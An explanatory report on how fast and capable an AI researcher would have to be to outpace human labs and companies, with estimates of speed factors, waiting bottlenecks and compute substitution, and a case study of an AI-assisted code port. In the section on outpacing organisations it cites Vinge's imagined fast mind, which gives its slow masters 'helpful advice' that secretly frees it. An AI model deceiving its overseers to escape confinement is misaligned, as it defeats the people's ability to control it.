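# The von Neumann comparison: how fast and how able a self-improving AI would have to be to outpace human organisations

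## What the comparison asks

The von Neumann comparison is a thought experiment about an AI system that has the ability of John von Neumann, the mathematician who died in 1957, but thinks many times faster than he did. The question is how fast, able and numerous such systems would have to be to make research progress more quickly than a laboratory, a company or a whole scientific field. In this report, *fast researcher* means the imagined system. No single text introduced the comparison, and the versions put forward by philosophers, computer scientists and forum commenters differ considerably in what they compare.

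Von Neumann is the usual example mainly because of his breadth. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical framework in 1932, worked on set theory, statistics and shock waves, took part in the atomic bomb project and later headed the American government's missile committee. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, lists him with Leonardo da Vinci, Leibniz, Franklin and Maxwell among the polymaths who have no trouble with any field. Breadth matters here because an organisation employs people in many specialities, and a single mind would have to cover them all to match it. Even von Neumann had gaps in his knowledge. In the early 1940s his friend Stanislaw Ulam gave him a mock doctoral examination, and he could not satisfactorily answer three of the questions, one each in differential geometry, number theory and algebra.

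Von Neumann's existence also proves that ability at his level is physically possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches a scenario in which people can build an AI at that level for this reason. But his existence doesn't show how to engineer such ability or what it would cost.

### Speed, ability, copies and subjective time

The *speed factor*, s, is how many times faster than a person the system does the same thinking. *Ability*, q, is how much research one worker produces in a given amount of thinking time, relative to the average researcher in the human organisation. Because q is relative, the same system has a higher q against a middling company than against an elite laboratory. *Copies*, n, is the number of instances of the system working at once.

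Multiplying the number of copies by their speed (s) and ability (q) gives the system's yearly output in average-researcher-years, assuming that thinking is the only limit on the work and that copies are as productive together as they would be alone. One copy with s = 50 and q = 10 would produce 500 average-researcher-years in a calendar year. Both assumptions are big, and much of the dispute is about them.

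*Subjective time* is time measured by the system's own thinking. At s = 50, the system goes through 50 subjective years in one calendar year, or about one a week.

| Speed factor (s) | Calendar time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 50 | 7.3 days | 50 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 2,700 years |

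A subjective year in this table is nearly 8,800 hours of uninterrupted thinking. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so running without breaks multiplies a system's speed advantage by roughly four.

### Where the idea comes from

The starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual rather than with an organisation, and it includes no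 speed factor.

Von Neumann also appears in this history because of a conversation Ulam reported, in which the two men discussed the accelerating progress of technology and its apparent approach to a "singularity" in human history. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats the remark as a name for the intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge's reading fits better, because the sentence Ulam recorded is about technology and ways of life and does not mention machines that design machines.

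Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also distinguished between a faster mind and a better one, and the whole comparison depends on that distinction. He asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of subjective years. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed could turn the weak sort into the strong. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence rests on the weak model. The fast researcher also fits that model, except that the mind being sped up is exceptional.

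Hall, writing fourteen years later, put the effects of speed into ordinary units. Ten years after the first human-level AI, he reckoned, the same software on hardware of the same price would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could then do the following:

- read an average book in one second with full comprehension;
- take a college course, homework included, in 10 minutes;
- write a well-researched book in two or three hours;
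- produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

Most of the list is consistent with s = 1,000. Ten minutes becomes about 167 subjective hours, a fair length for a course. Two or three hours become 2,000 to 3,000 hours of writing, which is a year or more of working days, and two weeks become 38 years. The claim about reading is the exception, since one second becomes less than 17 minutes and hardly anyone can read a whole book in that time. Hall's factor of 1,000 also requires computing speed to double every year for a decade. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the doubling time under Moore's law, the long-running regular growth of computing power, as a year and a half. At that rate, ten years would bring a factor of about 100.

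The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his three forms:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human does, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts.
- A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, without necessarily being faster.

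A single fast von Neumann is a speed superintelligence that starts from an unusually good mind. Many copies of it would also be a collective superintelligence. Neither is a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because by assumption they think nothing that a human could not have thought.

One forum commenter noted that human genes were enough to produce John von Neumann and that human neurons fire fewer than 1,000 times per second. The commenter concluded that there should be a direct, if long, path to an intelligence as strong as N von Neumanns working together at M times human speed, with N and M both at least 1,000. Someone replied that the genes had not combined at random and that the process had taken a long time. Both points weaken the argument as a guide to how soon anyone could build such a system, but not its claim that one is possible.

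### Which machine, against which organisation

With N and M at 1,000, the forum version yields a million von Neumann-years of thought per calendar year. One mind at s = 1,000,000 yields the same total, as do a million copies at human speed, but these workforces are very different. Suppose a proof needs ten years of thought and every step depends on the one before. A million copies at human speed would take ten years to finish it, as long as one copy would. The single fast mind would finish it in about five minutes, but it would have to learn every speciality itself and would have no colleagues with different ideas.

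Copies can learn different specialities and divide work as a small company does. Another forum discussion imagines a clone of the 25-year-old von Neumann who wants to build a chemical factory. He makes a dozen more clones, and one spends a few months studying chemical engineering, another accounting and a third industrial automation, before they plan the factory together.

The human side of the comparison varies even more. Good measured his machine against the cleverest individual. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The laboratory, the company and the research field lie between those two. The largest benchmark is the world economy. Yudkowsky describes the view that any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson,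 though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. A system could easily surpass the cleverest individual and still be negligible beside the world economy, so two people who disagree about "a fast von Neumann" may be using different human benchmarks.

Companies are a useful comparison because they already exceed individual humans in one respect. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, places corporations closest to the collective form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once, as long as the work divides into pieces a person can handle, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The site adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. This last claim is untested, though many people find it persuasive.

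Adding one fast AI researcher to a laboratory of 1,000 scientists may make the laboratory advance much faster, even if that researcher alone could not match the 1,000. Inside the laboratory, the AI can use its instruments, data and staff. In this comparison, however, the two are rivals, so the AI needs its own access to whatever the work requires.

To *outpace* an organisation means to make more progress on the same problems per calendar year. The problems must be the same because a fast mathematician could otherwise "outpace" a vaccine maker by proving theorems. Hutter separates "insiders", who live at the accelerated speed, from "outsiders", who watch at the ordinary one, and asks whether insiders could notice an explosion at all if everything around them sped up uniformly. Human organisations work at the outsiders' speed, so a lead over them has to be measured in calendar time rather than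 in the time a fast mind experiences.

Outpacing human organisations here means doing research faster than they do, which is narrower than earning more or gaining power. AISafety.info's other example of corporate ability is selling coffee in thousands of places at once, which is an excellent way to earn money but produces no discoveries. An AI can also gain power without doing research. Vinge's prisoner uses its extra years to devise "helpful advice" that also sets it free, and it need not advance any science to do so. A fast researcher might beat human organisations on one of these measures and lose to them on the others.

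### The argument in five premises

The argument that a fast researcher would outpace a human organisation and keep widening its lead depends on five premises, each of which has opponents.

1. *Engineers can build a system with top human research ability.* Vinge names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as the authors of widely respected arguments against machine minds.

2. *Such a system can run much faster than a person.* The title of one forum post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, states the main objection, although a commenter there calculates that dedicated hardware could run AI models one to two million times faster than the brain if someone supplied vastly more silicon.

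3. *Faster thinking gives correspondingly faster research.* Bostrom himself grants that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, and Vinge and the computer scientist Toby Walsh both use the example of a sped-up dog to deny that speed makes up for missing ability.

4. *An organisation gains less from extra people than a mind gains from extra speed.* The physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to single out AI when billions of human minds already exist, a remark that *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes in order to answer it, and Hall holds that the scientific community can learn without the limits of its individual members.

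5. *The system can reinvest its gains in more speed, ability or copies.* Hanson, in the debate that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book, observes that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and Walsh expects diminishing returns.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* defends the third premise using a room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside, a speed factor of 365. The essay suggests that people who doubt that speed helps are imagining something like this room, with all its handicaps for whoever is inside. An AI would escape most of those handicaps or could reduce them. How much of them would remain is an empirical question, and the answer differs between fields such as mathematics and cell biology.

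*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) offers some evidence of what specialists believe about the fifth premise. It reports a survey that asked AI researchers about a version of the premise: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents rated this argument 41–60% likely to be broadly correct, and the result has hardly changed since 2016. That is a much higher bar than outpacing a laboratory, for which any lead would be enough. The near-even rating shows that researchers have not settled the question, but it is not evidence that the true chance is one half.

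The first four premises support the claim that the fast researcher would get ahead. The fifth supports only the claim that its lead would keep growing, so someone who rejects the fifth can still expect a machine that outpaces a laboratory by a fixed factor for years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the reinvestment into separate feedback loops, each with its own time lag, so it could succeed in some loops and fail in others.

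If, as in the fourth premise, extra researchers add little to a human organisation because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, extra copies of the machine may well add little for the same reasons. In Yudkowsky's most pessimistic scenario, the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The size of the human organisation and N would then make almost no difference, and the argument would have to rest on M and on the quality of the individual mind. Anyone who expects the advantage to come mainly from a large population of copies has to assume that extra people, or things like people, add a fair amount to the output. In that case, a large human organisation is harder to outpace than the fourth premise suggests.

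## How fast an artificial researcher could think

The usual argument for an enormous speed factor compares neurons with computer chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion clock cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Bostrom gives these figures in a passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He draws a fairly narrow conclusion from them: because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. Hendrycks (2023) goes much further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that, all else being equal, an AI could think a million times faster than a person, so each second it spent deciding what to say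 would give it the equivalent of 11 days.

All else is far from equal, because a chip gets very little thinking done in one clock cycle.

### From clock cycles to a speed factor

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes the delays on the A100, an AI chip with a clock speed of 1.41 GHz. One cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds, but fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The fastest possible matrix multiplication on this chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

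A model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. To produce one token, it passes its data through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any one line of reasoning, because the model needs all the earlier tokens before it can produce the next.

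Turning 50 tokens a second into a speed factor requires a human rate to compare it with. One commenter on the post assumed that a quick typist manages a word a second and that 50 tokens make about 20 words, which gives s = 20. Against someone who reads four words a second, the same model has s = 5. Neither typing nor reading is quite what a researcher does when thinking, so it is better to time a whole problem:

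s = H / (d × m × T)

Here H is the time a person needs to solve the problem, d is the delay of one multiplication, m is the number of consecutive multiplications for each token, and T is the number of tokens the model writes before it has the answer. The table shows the results for different values of d and T when H is one hour and m is 200.

| Delay per multiplication (d) | Tokens needed (T) | Model's time | Speed factor (s) |
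|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 20,000 | 400 seconds | 9 |
| 100 microseconds | 200,000 | 4,000 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4.5 microseconds | 20,000 | 18 seconds | 200 |
| 0.9 nanoseconds | 20,000 | 3.6 milliseconds | 1,000,000 |

A model that rambles or tries many approaches that fail can be slower than a person, even though its chip runs at over a billion cycles a second. The factor of 200 would require every multiplication to run at the chip's minimum delay. The multiplications in a large model are too big for that, so engineers would have to split each one among many chips and accept extra delays for the signals between them. To reach Hendrycks's factor of a million, in the last row, the chip would have to finish a matrix multiplication in little more than one clock cycle. A thought experiment about a company of fast AIs assumes s = 50, which would mean writing about 280 tokens a second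 on this problem.

The post concludes that today's models do not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. It notes that the brain performs an estimated 10^15 operations a second, enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and recommends comparing total computing power instead of speed. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that writes twenty times faster than a typist has a modest speed advantage. Comparing total computing power also doesn't distinguish one fast mind from many slow ones. The post dates from 2024, and newer chips and model designs change d and m, but the calculation is the same.

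*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can take in several books in seconds. A person takes hours to read one. Models can read this fast because the whole text is available from the start, so they can process many of its tokens together, whereas they have to write their own tokens one at a time. The same system can therefore have a speed factor in the thousands for reading and around ten for reasoning. A single value of s for the fast researcher hides this difference, and the value for reasoning matters most for research.

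### Could special hardware reach a million?

The commenter who arrived at a factor of one to two million assumed a design in which every connection in the network has its own multiplying circuit, much as every synapse in the brain has its own tissue. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as there are on an H100, the A100's successor. Someone objected that a single chip with 10^15 of these circuits, roughly brain scale, would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so a clock signal that had to reach the whole chip would run only 300 times as fast as the brain's roughly 1,000 steps a second.

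The commenter replied that engineers would spread the circuits over about 10,000 chips joined by optical links, with each cluster of chips handling one layer. This answers the objection about a single clock signal, but the layers must still run in order, and the commenter's estimate assumes that the chips can finish each one in about ten cycles. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build this machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns far more from the same silicon and electricity.

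Chess is a counterexample to another participant's claim that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to think to match the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at normal speed because it ran on a supercomputer. The first AI with von Neumann's ability might likewise think more slowly than he did, and become fast only as hardware and software improved.

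### Hanson's "top cheap speed"

Hanson has made the most careful case for very high speeds, but it concerns a different kind of machine, the *em* (short for emulation), which is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, neuron by neuron. *Scales*, a chapter of his book on ems, defines the *top cheap speed* as the highest speed at which the cost of running an em is still nearly proportional to its speed. Above that speed, each further gain costs disproportionately more.

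An em's cost should stay proportional to its speed over a wide range because the brain has so many slow parts working at once. One fast circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the em's speed, its owner buys twice as many circuits and gives each half as many neurons. Once the computation for each neuron is spread as widely as it can be, extra hardware helps little.

*Scales* estimates the limit in two ways:

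- Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. If signal delays set the limit, an em with a brain of normal size could run between one million and 300 million times faster than a person.
- A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits can switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these circuit cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain.

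According to the website of *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulated mind is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster.

The 10,000 cycles are an assumption, as no one has written the program. The estimate also relies on the fastest switching anyone has achieved, and Hanson accepts that the cost of energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed. With the fastest switching, one 10,000-cycle step of the emulation takes 15 nanoseconds. One step of a language model on the A100 takes 100 microseconds, nearly 7,000 times as long. So most of the gap between Hanson's million and the factor of about ten for a language model comes from comparing imagined hardware built for speed with real hardware run as cheaply as possible. His argument shows that physics probably allows a very fast mind, but it is little evidence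 of how fast the first artificial researchers will be.

### One fast instance or many slow ones

The owner of machines that can run 1,000 instances at human speed has to choose how many instances to run (n) and how fast to run each one (s, as a multiple of human speed). If the cost of running an instance is proportional to its speed, as it is for ems below the top cheap speed, any n and s that multiply to 1,000 are possible. If cost instead rises with the square of speed, an instance at 10 times human speed costs 100 times as much, so the machines can run only 10 of them. The square is only an illustration, since the real penalty depends on the chip and the model.

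| Speed factor (s) | Copies if cost rises in proportion to speed | Copies if cost rises with the square of speed | Total thinking per year in the square case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 5 | 200 | 40 | 200 years |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 years |
| 30 | 33 | 1 | about 30 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | none | none |

If cost rises in proportion to speed, the owner loses no total thinking time by running the artificial researcher faster, and it solves a problem whose steps depend on one another much sooner. If cost rises with the square of speed, going from s = 1 to s = 30 loses 97% of the total thinking time. That might still be worth it for a problem that can't be divided, but not for designing a thousand separate experiments.

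Running ems faster even saves a little money, because it reduces the memory needed for the same amount of work. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning with two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs twice the computing power, but about the same amount of memory. One em at s = 1,000 therefore needs about a thousandth of the memory of 1,000 ems at human speed. The saving is small because memory costs so much less than computing. On Hanson's middle estimate, the two costs are equal only when an em slows down to one ten-billionth of human speed.

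Owners of language models, by contrast, have reason to run more copies rather than faster ones. Many instances can share one stored copy of the model, and serving them together gives the A100 the large multiplications it needs to run efficiently. Extra instances therefore add little cost, while extra speed leaves part of the chip idle. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four a year. At that rate, the same money would buy 64 times as many instances after three years, but each could be just as slow as before. They also say that more computing power can speed up a machine's thinking through either faster sequential steps or more parallel work, with diminishing returns. Parallel work brings an answer sooner only if the problem can be divided, so for the fast researcher it should count towards n, not s.

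### Nights and weekends

A system that runs without breaks works roughly four times as many hours as a human researcher. The ratio is 4.2 over a week (168 hours against 40) and about 4.4 over a year, because people also take holidays. At s = 10, such a system does 42 working weeks of thinking in one calendar week. This factor should stay separate from s, because a speed factor calculated from calendar dates already includes nights and weekends, and multiplying it by 4.2 would count them twice.

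The factor is approximate. Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work. If a researcher concentrates properly for only 20 hours a week, a machine that runs all week works 8.4 times as many hours. A human organisation can reduce this advantage by working in shifts or by handing work between offices in different time zones. Machines also break down, and their work stops when it depends on a decision from someone who is asleep.

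### What the Bun port measured

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate a large program in 11 days, and the project left unusually good records of how long everything took. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner had created it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025, and that Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The most impressive numbers therefore come from an employee of the company that sells the model.

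The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Bun's account describes about 50 automated workflows in which some instances of Claude wrote code, at least two others checked each change for faults, and another fixed them. At its peak, the project ran 64 instances at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per instance. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and repairing the workflows. The bill came to around $165,000 at the public price. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

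A year is 33 times as long as 11 days, which makes it tempting to say that Claude worked 33 times faster than a person. But the port had 64 workers where the human team would have had three, a factor of 21, and they could work around the clock, a factor of 4.4. Those two factors alone would give a gain of more than 90. If all 64 instances were busy the whole time, they used about 16,900 hours to replace roughly 6,000 hours of engineering, so each hour of an instance was worth only 0.36 of an engineer's hour:

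21 × 4.4 × 0.36 ≈ 33

The 0.36 figure combines speed with ability, and it is probably too low because the instances were not always busy. As a check, the project's 690 million output tokens, spread over 64 instances and 11 days, average 11 tokens a second per instance, including waiting time. If each instance wrote at 50 tokens a second while working, the instances wrote for about 3,800 hours in total, and each hour of writing did the work of about 1.6 engineer-hours. To do 50 engineer-hours of work in an hour, each instance would have had to write about 1,600 tokens a second. So almost all of the saving in calendar time came from running many copies day and night, and very little came from any one copy working faster than an engineer. The instances used much of the speed they had to check one another's work.

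Gergely, in *The Pulse*, breaks the project into stages. Translating the files took about two days. Fixing the errors the compiler reported took from midnight to 11:30 in the morning, while Sumner and his colleagues slept. Running the tests locally took about another two days, and getting them to pass on all the required systems took about three. Most of the 11 days therefore went into making the code work after the instances had written it.

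The commit history, the record of each saved change, shows the same pattern. kiriz reports in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* that the median gap between commits was nine seconds, but the average was 2.1 minutes because of waits for automated tests, and the longest gap was more than six hours. kiriz takes the nine seconds to be the time the model needed to write one piece of code. But dozens of instances were saving to the same project, so one would expect short gaps even if each instance wrote slowly. Only 88 of the 6,755 commits came from Sumner's own computer, but he also designed the process and kept changing it when it went wrong.

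The speed-up also depends on what counts as finished. The 11 days end when Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version, though he wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no tagged release by 27 July, 85 days after the start, and 2,475 proposed changes from Bun's automated account still open. The calendar speed-up is at most about four if Sumner's one-year estimate for a human team includes getting to a release, but 33 is the fairer number if the estimate covers only the translation. The new code passed the whole existing test suite before the merge, and Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19 faults the rewrite is known to have introduced.

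Anthropic reports that its individual developers moved ten code packages, some with hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month, and says that such projects used to take years. This makes it less likely that Bun was a fluke, though the company is again describing its own product. Like Bun, these projects all had a working program to copy. Bun also had more than a million automated checks, so an instance could quickly find out whether it had made a mistake. A researcher with a new idea usually has nothing comparable, so 33 is better treated as a figure for translating code than as a forecast of how fast research would go.

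### Time horizons are not speeds

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person eight hours. People easily mistake the horizon for speed, but it depends only on the human's time and the model's success rate. The model might need 20 minutes for an eight-hour task (s = 24) or 16 hours (s = 0.5), and its horizon would be the same.

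A long horizon is therefore evidence of ability and reliability. Speed does not make up for a lack of either. At s = 1,000, a model with an eight-hour horizon would get through an eight-hour task in 29 seconds but would still fail half the time. When a test exposes the failure at once, as Bun's tests often did, the model can try again, and its speed is very useful. Without such a test, errors build up. In a project of ten eight-hour tasks, each relying on the one before, the model would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts if the failures were independent.

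## What faster thinking cannot speed up

Every research project includes some steps that take the same time however fast the researcher thinks. Cells have to grow, a computer has to finish a long run, and a colleague has to answer an e-mail. The *waiting share*, w, is the fraction of a project's original duration that these steps take up. The third premise, that faster thinking gives correspondingly faster research, holds only when w is very small.

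Suppose a project used to take one year. The waiting took w of that year and still does. The thinking took the remaining 1 − w, and at speed factor s it takes (1 − w)/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only some of its steps are sped up.

| Waiting share (w) | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 50 | Speed-up at s = 1,000 | Limit at any speed |
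|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

As s grows, thinking time shrinks to almost nothing and the project's speed-up approaches 1/w, where w is the waiting share. The speed-up reaches half that limit when s is (1 − w)/w, which is 9 for a waiting share of 10% and 99 for a waiting share of 1%. After that, no increase in s can double the rate of progress. With w at 10%, raising s from 50 to 1,000,000 increases the speed-up from 8.5 to 10. Keeping s at 50 and halving w to 5% increases it from 8.5 to 14.5.

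It is hard to measure w because people fill their waiting time with other work. In a 100-day project, for example, experiments might run one after another for 40 days, with the researcher idle for 10 of those days and writing up earlier results for the other 30. Here w is 40% and the limit is 2.5, because faster thinking would cut the writing to almost no time but the experiments would still take 40 days. Counting only the idle days would put w at 10%.

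### A year in a sealed room

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* asks what anyone would use a cartoon room for if its two occupants lived through a year for every day that passed outside. People, objects and messages can get through the door only once per outside day, so a researcher whose hard drive fails, or who needs a reply to one e-mail, may have to wait until the year is up. Without outsiders to criticise the work, even a group can spend months on a mistake or reinvent something that is standard in another field. The occupants also age normally, so anyone who used the room to collect a dozen doctorates would be past the best years of their life when they came out a few weeks later.

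According to the essay, the room is most useful in races where a year's head start is worth millions. A technology company could send in its programmers to fix a backlog of bugs, or a hedge fund could send in its analysts. But colleagues outside would still have to test the programmers' code, review it and send it to customers at ordinary speed. The essay explains this limit with Amdahl's law.

The essay points out that an emulated mind on a computer can use the internet, rely on ordinary power stations and chip factories, and work on something else when one task stalls. It doesn't age, and its owner can slow it down when there is nothing to do. The essay is convincing about supplies and ageing, but the internet connection helps less than it seems to. At s = 365, a web page that loads in one second takes a tolerable six subjective minutes, but a colleague's reply the next day takes a subjective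 year, as long as the longest wait for the room's door.

The room is better than a computer in one respect, because everything inside it speeds up along with the people. Wine and cheese would age a year for every day outside, and a laboratory could run experiments on primate ageing very quickly if its technicians lived there. An equally fast AI would still have to wait a calendar year for a monkey to age a year, so a biologist might gain more from the room than from a fast mind.

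### A mind too fast for its computers

In a thought experiment posted on a forum, an artificial brain runs a million times faster than a human one. From the brain's point of view, its gigahertz workstation runs at a kilohertz, and compiling a simple program (translating it into a form the machine can run) takes a year. Its virtual room is dark and empty because no graphics chip can draw the 60 million frames a second needed for a smooth picture. The author concludes that such a mind should avoid engineering and do work that needs little computing, such as reading, writing a book every 30 seconds and persuading people.

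The problem is milder at lower speeds. With s = 50, a 30-second compilation takes 25 subjective minutes and a week-long simulation takes nearly a subjective year. With s = 1,000,000, the same simulation takes about 19,000 subjective years.

Commenters disagreed about how much working time is spent waiting for machines. One, who wrote scientific simulations, put it at 1%, although some of the simulations ran for days or weeks. Another replied that a single week-long run takes up 1% of two years, and that waiting took 10 to 30% of the day in their own job in video games. The first commenter then admitted to treating long runs as short holidays and raised the estimate to about 10%, which lowers the limit on the speed-up from 100 to about 10. Nobody had timed the waits, but the exchange shows that even an experienced programmer can easily underestimate w.

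The same commenter proposed making up the loss by dividing a game into 100 pieces, writing the code for all of them and compiling everything at once, reasoning that 100 pieces, each finished ten times faster, would give a 1,000-fold gain. The other objected that by the time the mind saw the first result, it would have spent a subjective year on the other pieces and forgotten the details. The commenter who proposed the division replied that the mind would also have plenty of time to write good notes.

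Notes might well solve the memory problem, but the 1,000-fold gain also requires enough computers to process 100 pieces at once, and the pieces must not depend on one another. If each of 100 experiments has to build on the result of the last, the series goes only ten times faster.

### Trading thinking for computing power

Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed, but researchers can often think longer and run fewer experiments. Economists describe this choice with a *constant-elasticity production function*. Applied to AI research, it makes the rate of progress Y depend on the amount of thinking L and the amount of computing power K:

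Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the importance of computing power, and ρ determines how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other. The *elasticity of substitution* is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power only up to a limit, but there is no such limit when it is 1 or above.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives computing power and thinking equal weight and holds computing power at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking increases, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. When ρ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the waiting share and L as the speed factor. Higher elasticities describe research in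 which thinking can replace more of the waiting.

| Elasticity | ρ | Gain from 50 times the thinking | Gain from 1,000 times the thinking | Gain from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 5.8 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.1 | 32 | no limit |

The limits in the last column have received most of the attention, but they matter little at moderate speeds. With 50 times the thinking, research speeds up 4.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 5.8-fold at 0.91, although the limits for those two elasticities differ by a factor of 32. Even at an elasticity of 1, where nothing caps progress, 50 times the thinking speeds up research only about sevenfold.

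### Why the estimates conflict

Economists' estimates for the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies limits of about 2 to 100 times the present speed. Sceptics at the research institute Epoch AI cite an elasticity of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit AI research to about six times its present speed.

Estimates from factories may not apply well to laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI companies directly. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, to see how much more computing power per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of computing.

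Their main model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, instead of raw computing power, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace a large experiment.

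The two results conflict because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing per employee, as one would expect if it can replace labour. Large experiments became more expensive because the companies' largest models grew so quickly, but companies kept paying for them, as one would expect if nothing could replace them. Which economic model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large AI models from small experiments.

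The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments a company can afford never changes in their data. This makes the estimate near zero especially weak. The high estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing, and a different method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1. With equal weights, 0.89 would still allow a gain of more than 300, but only with an enormous amount of thinking.

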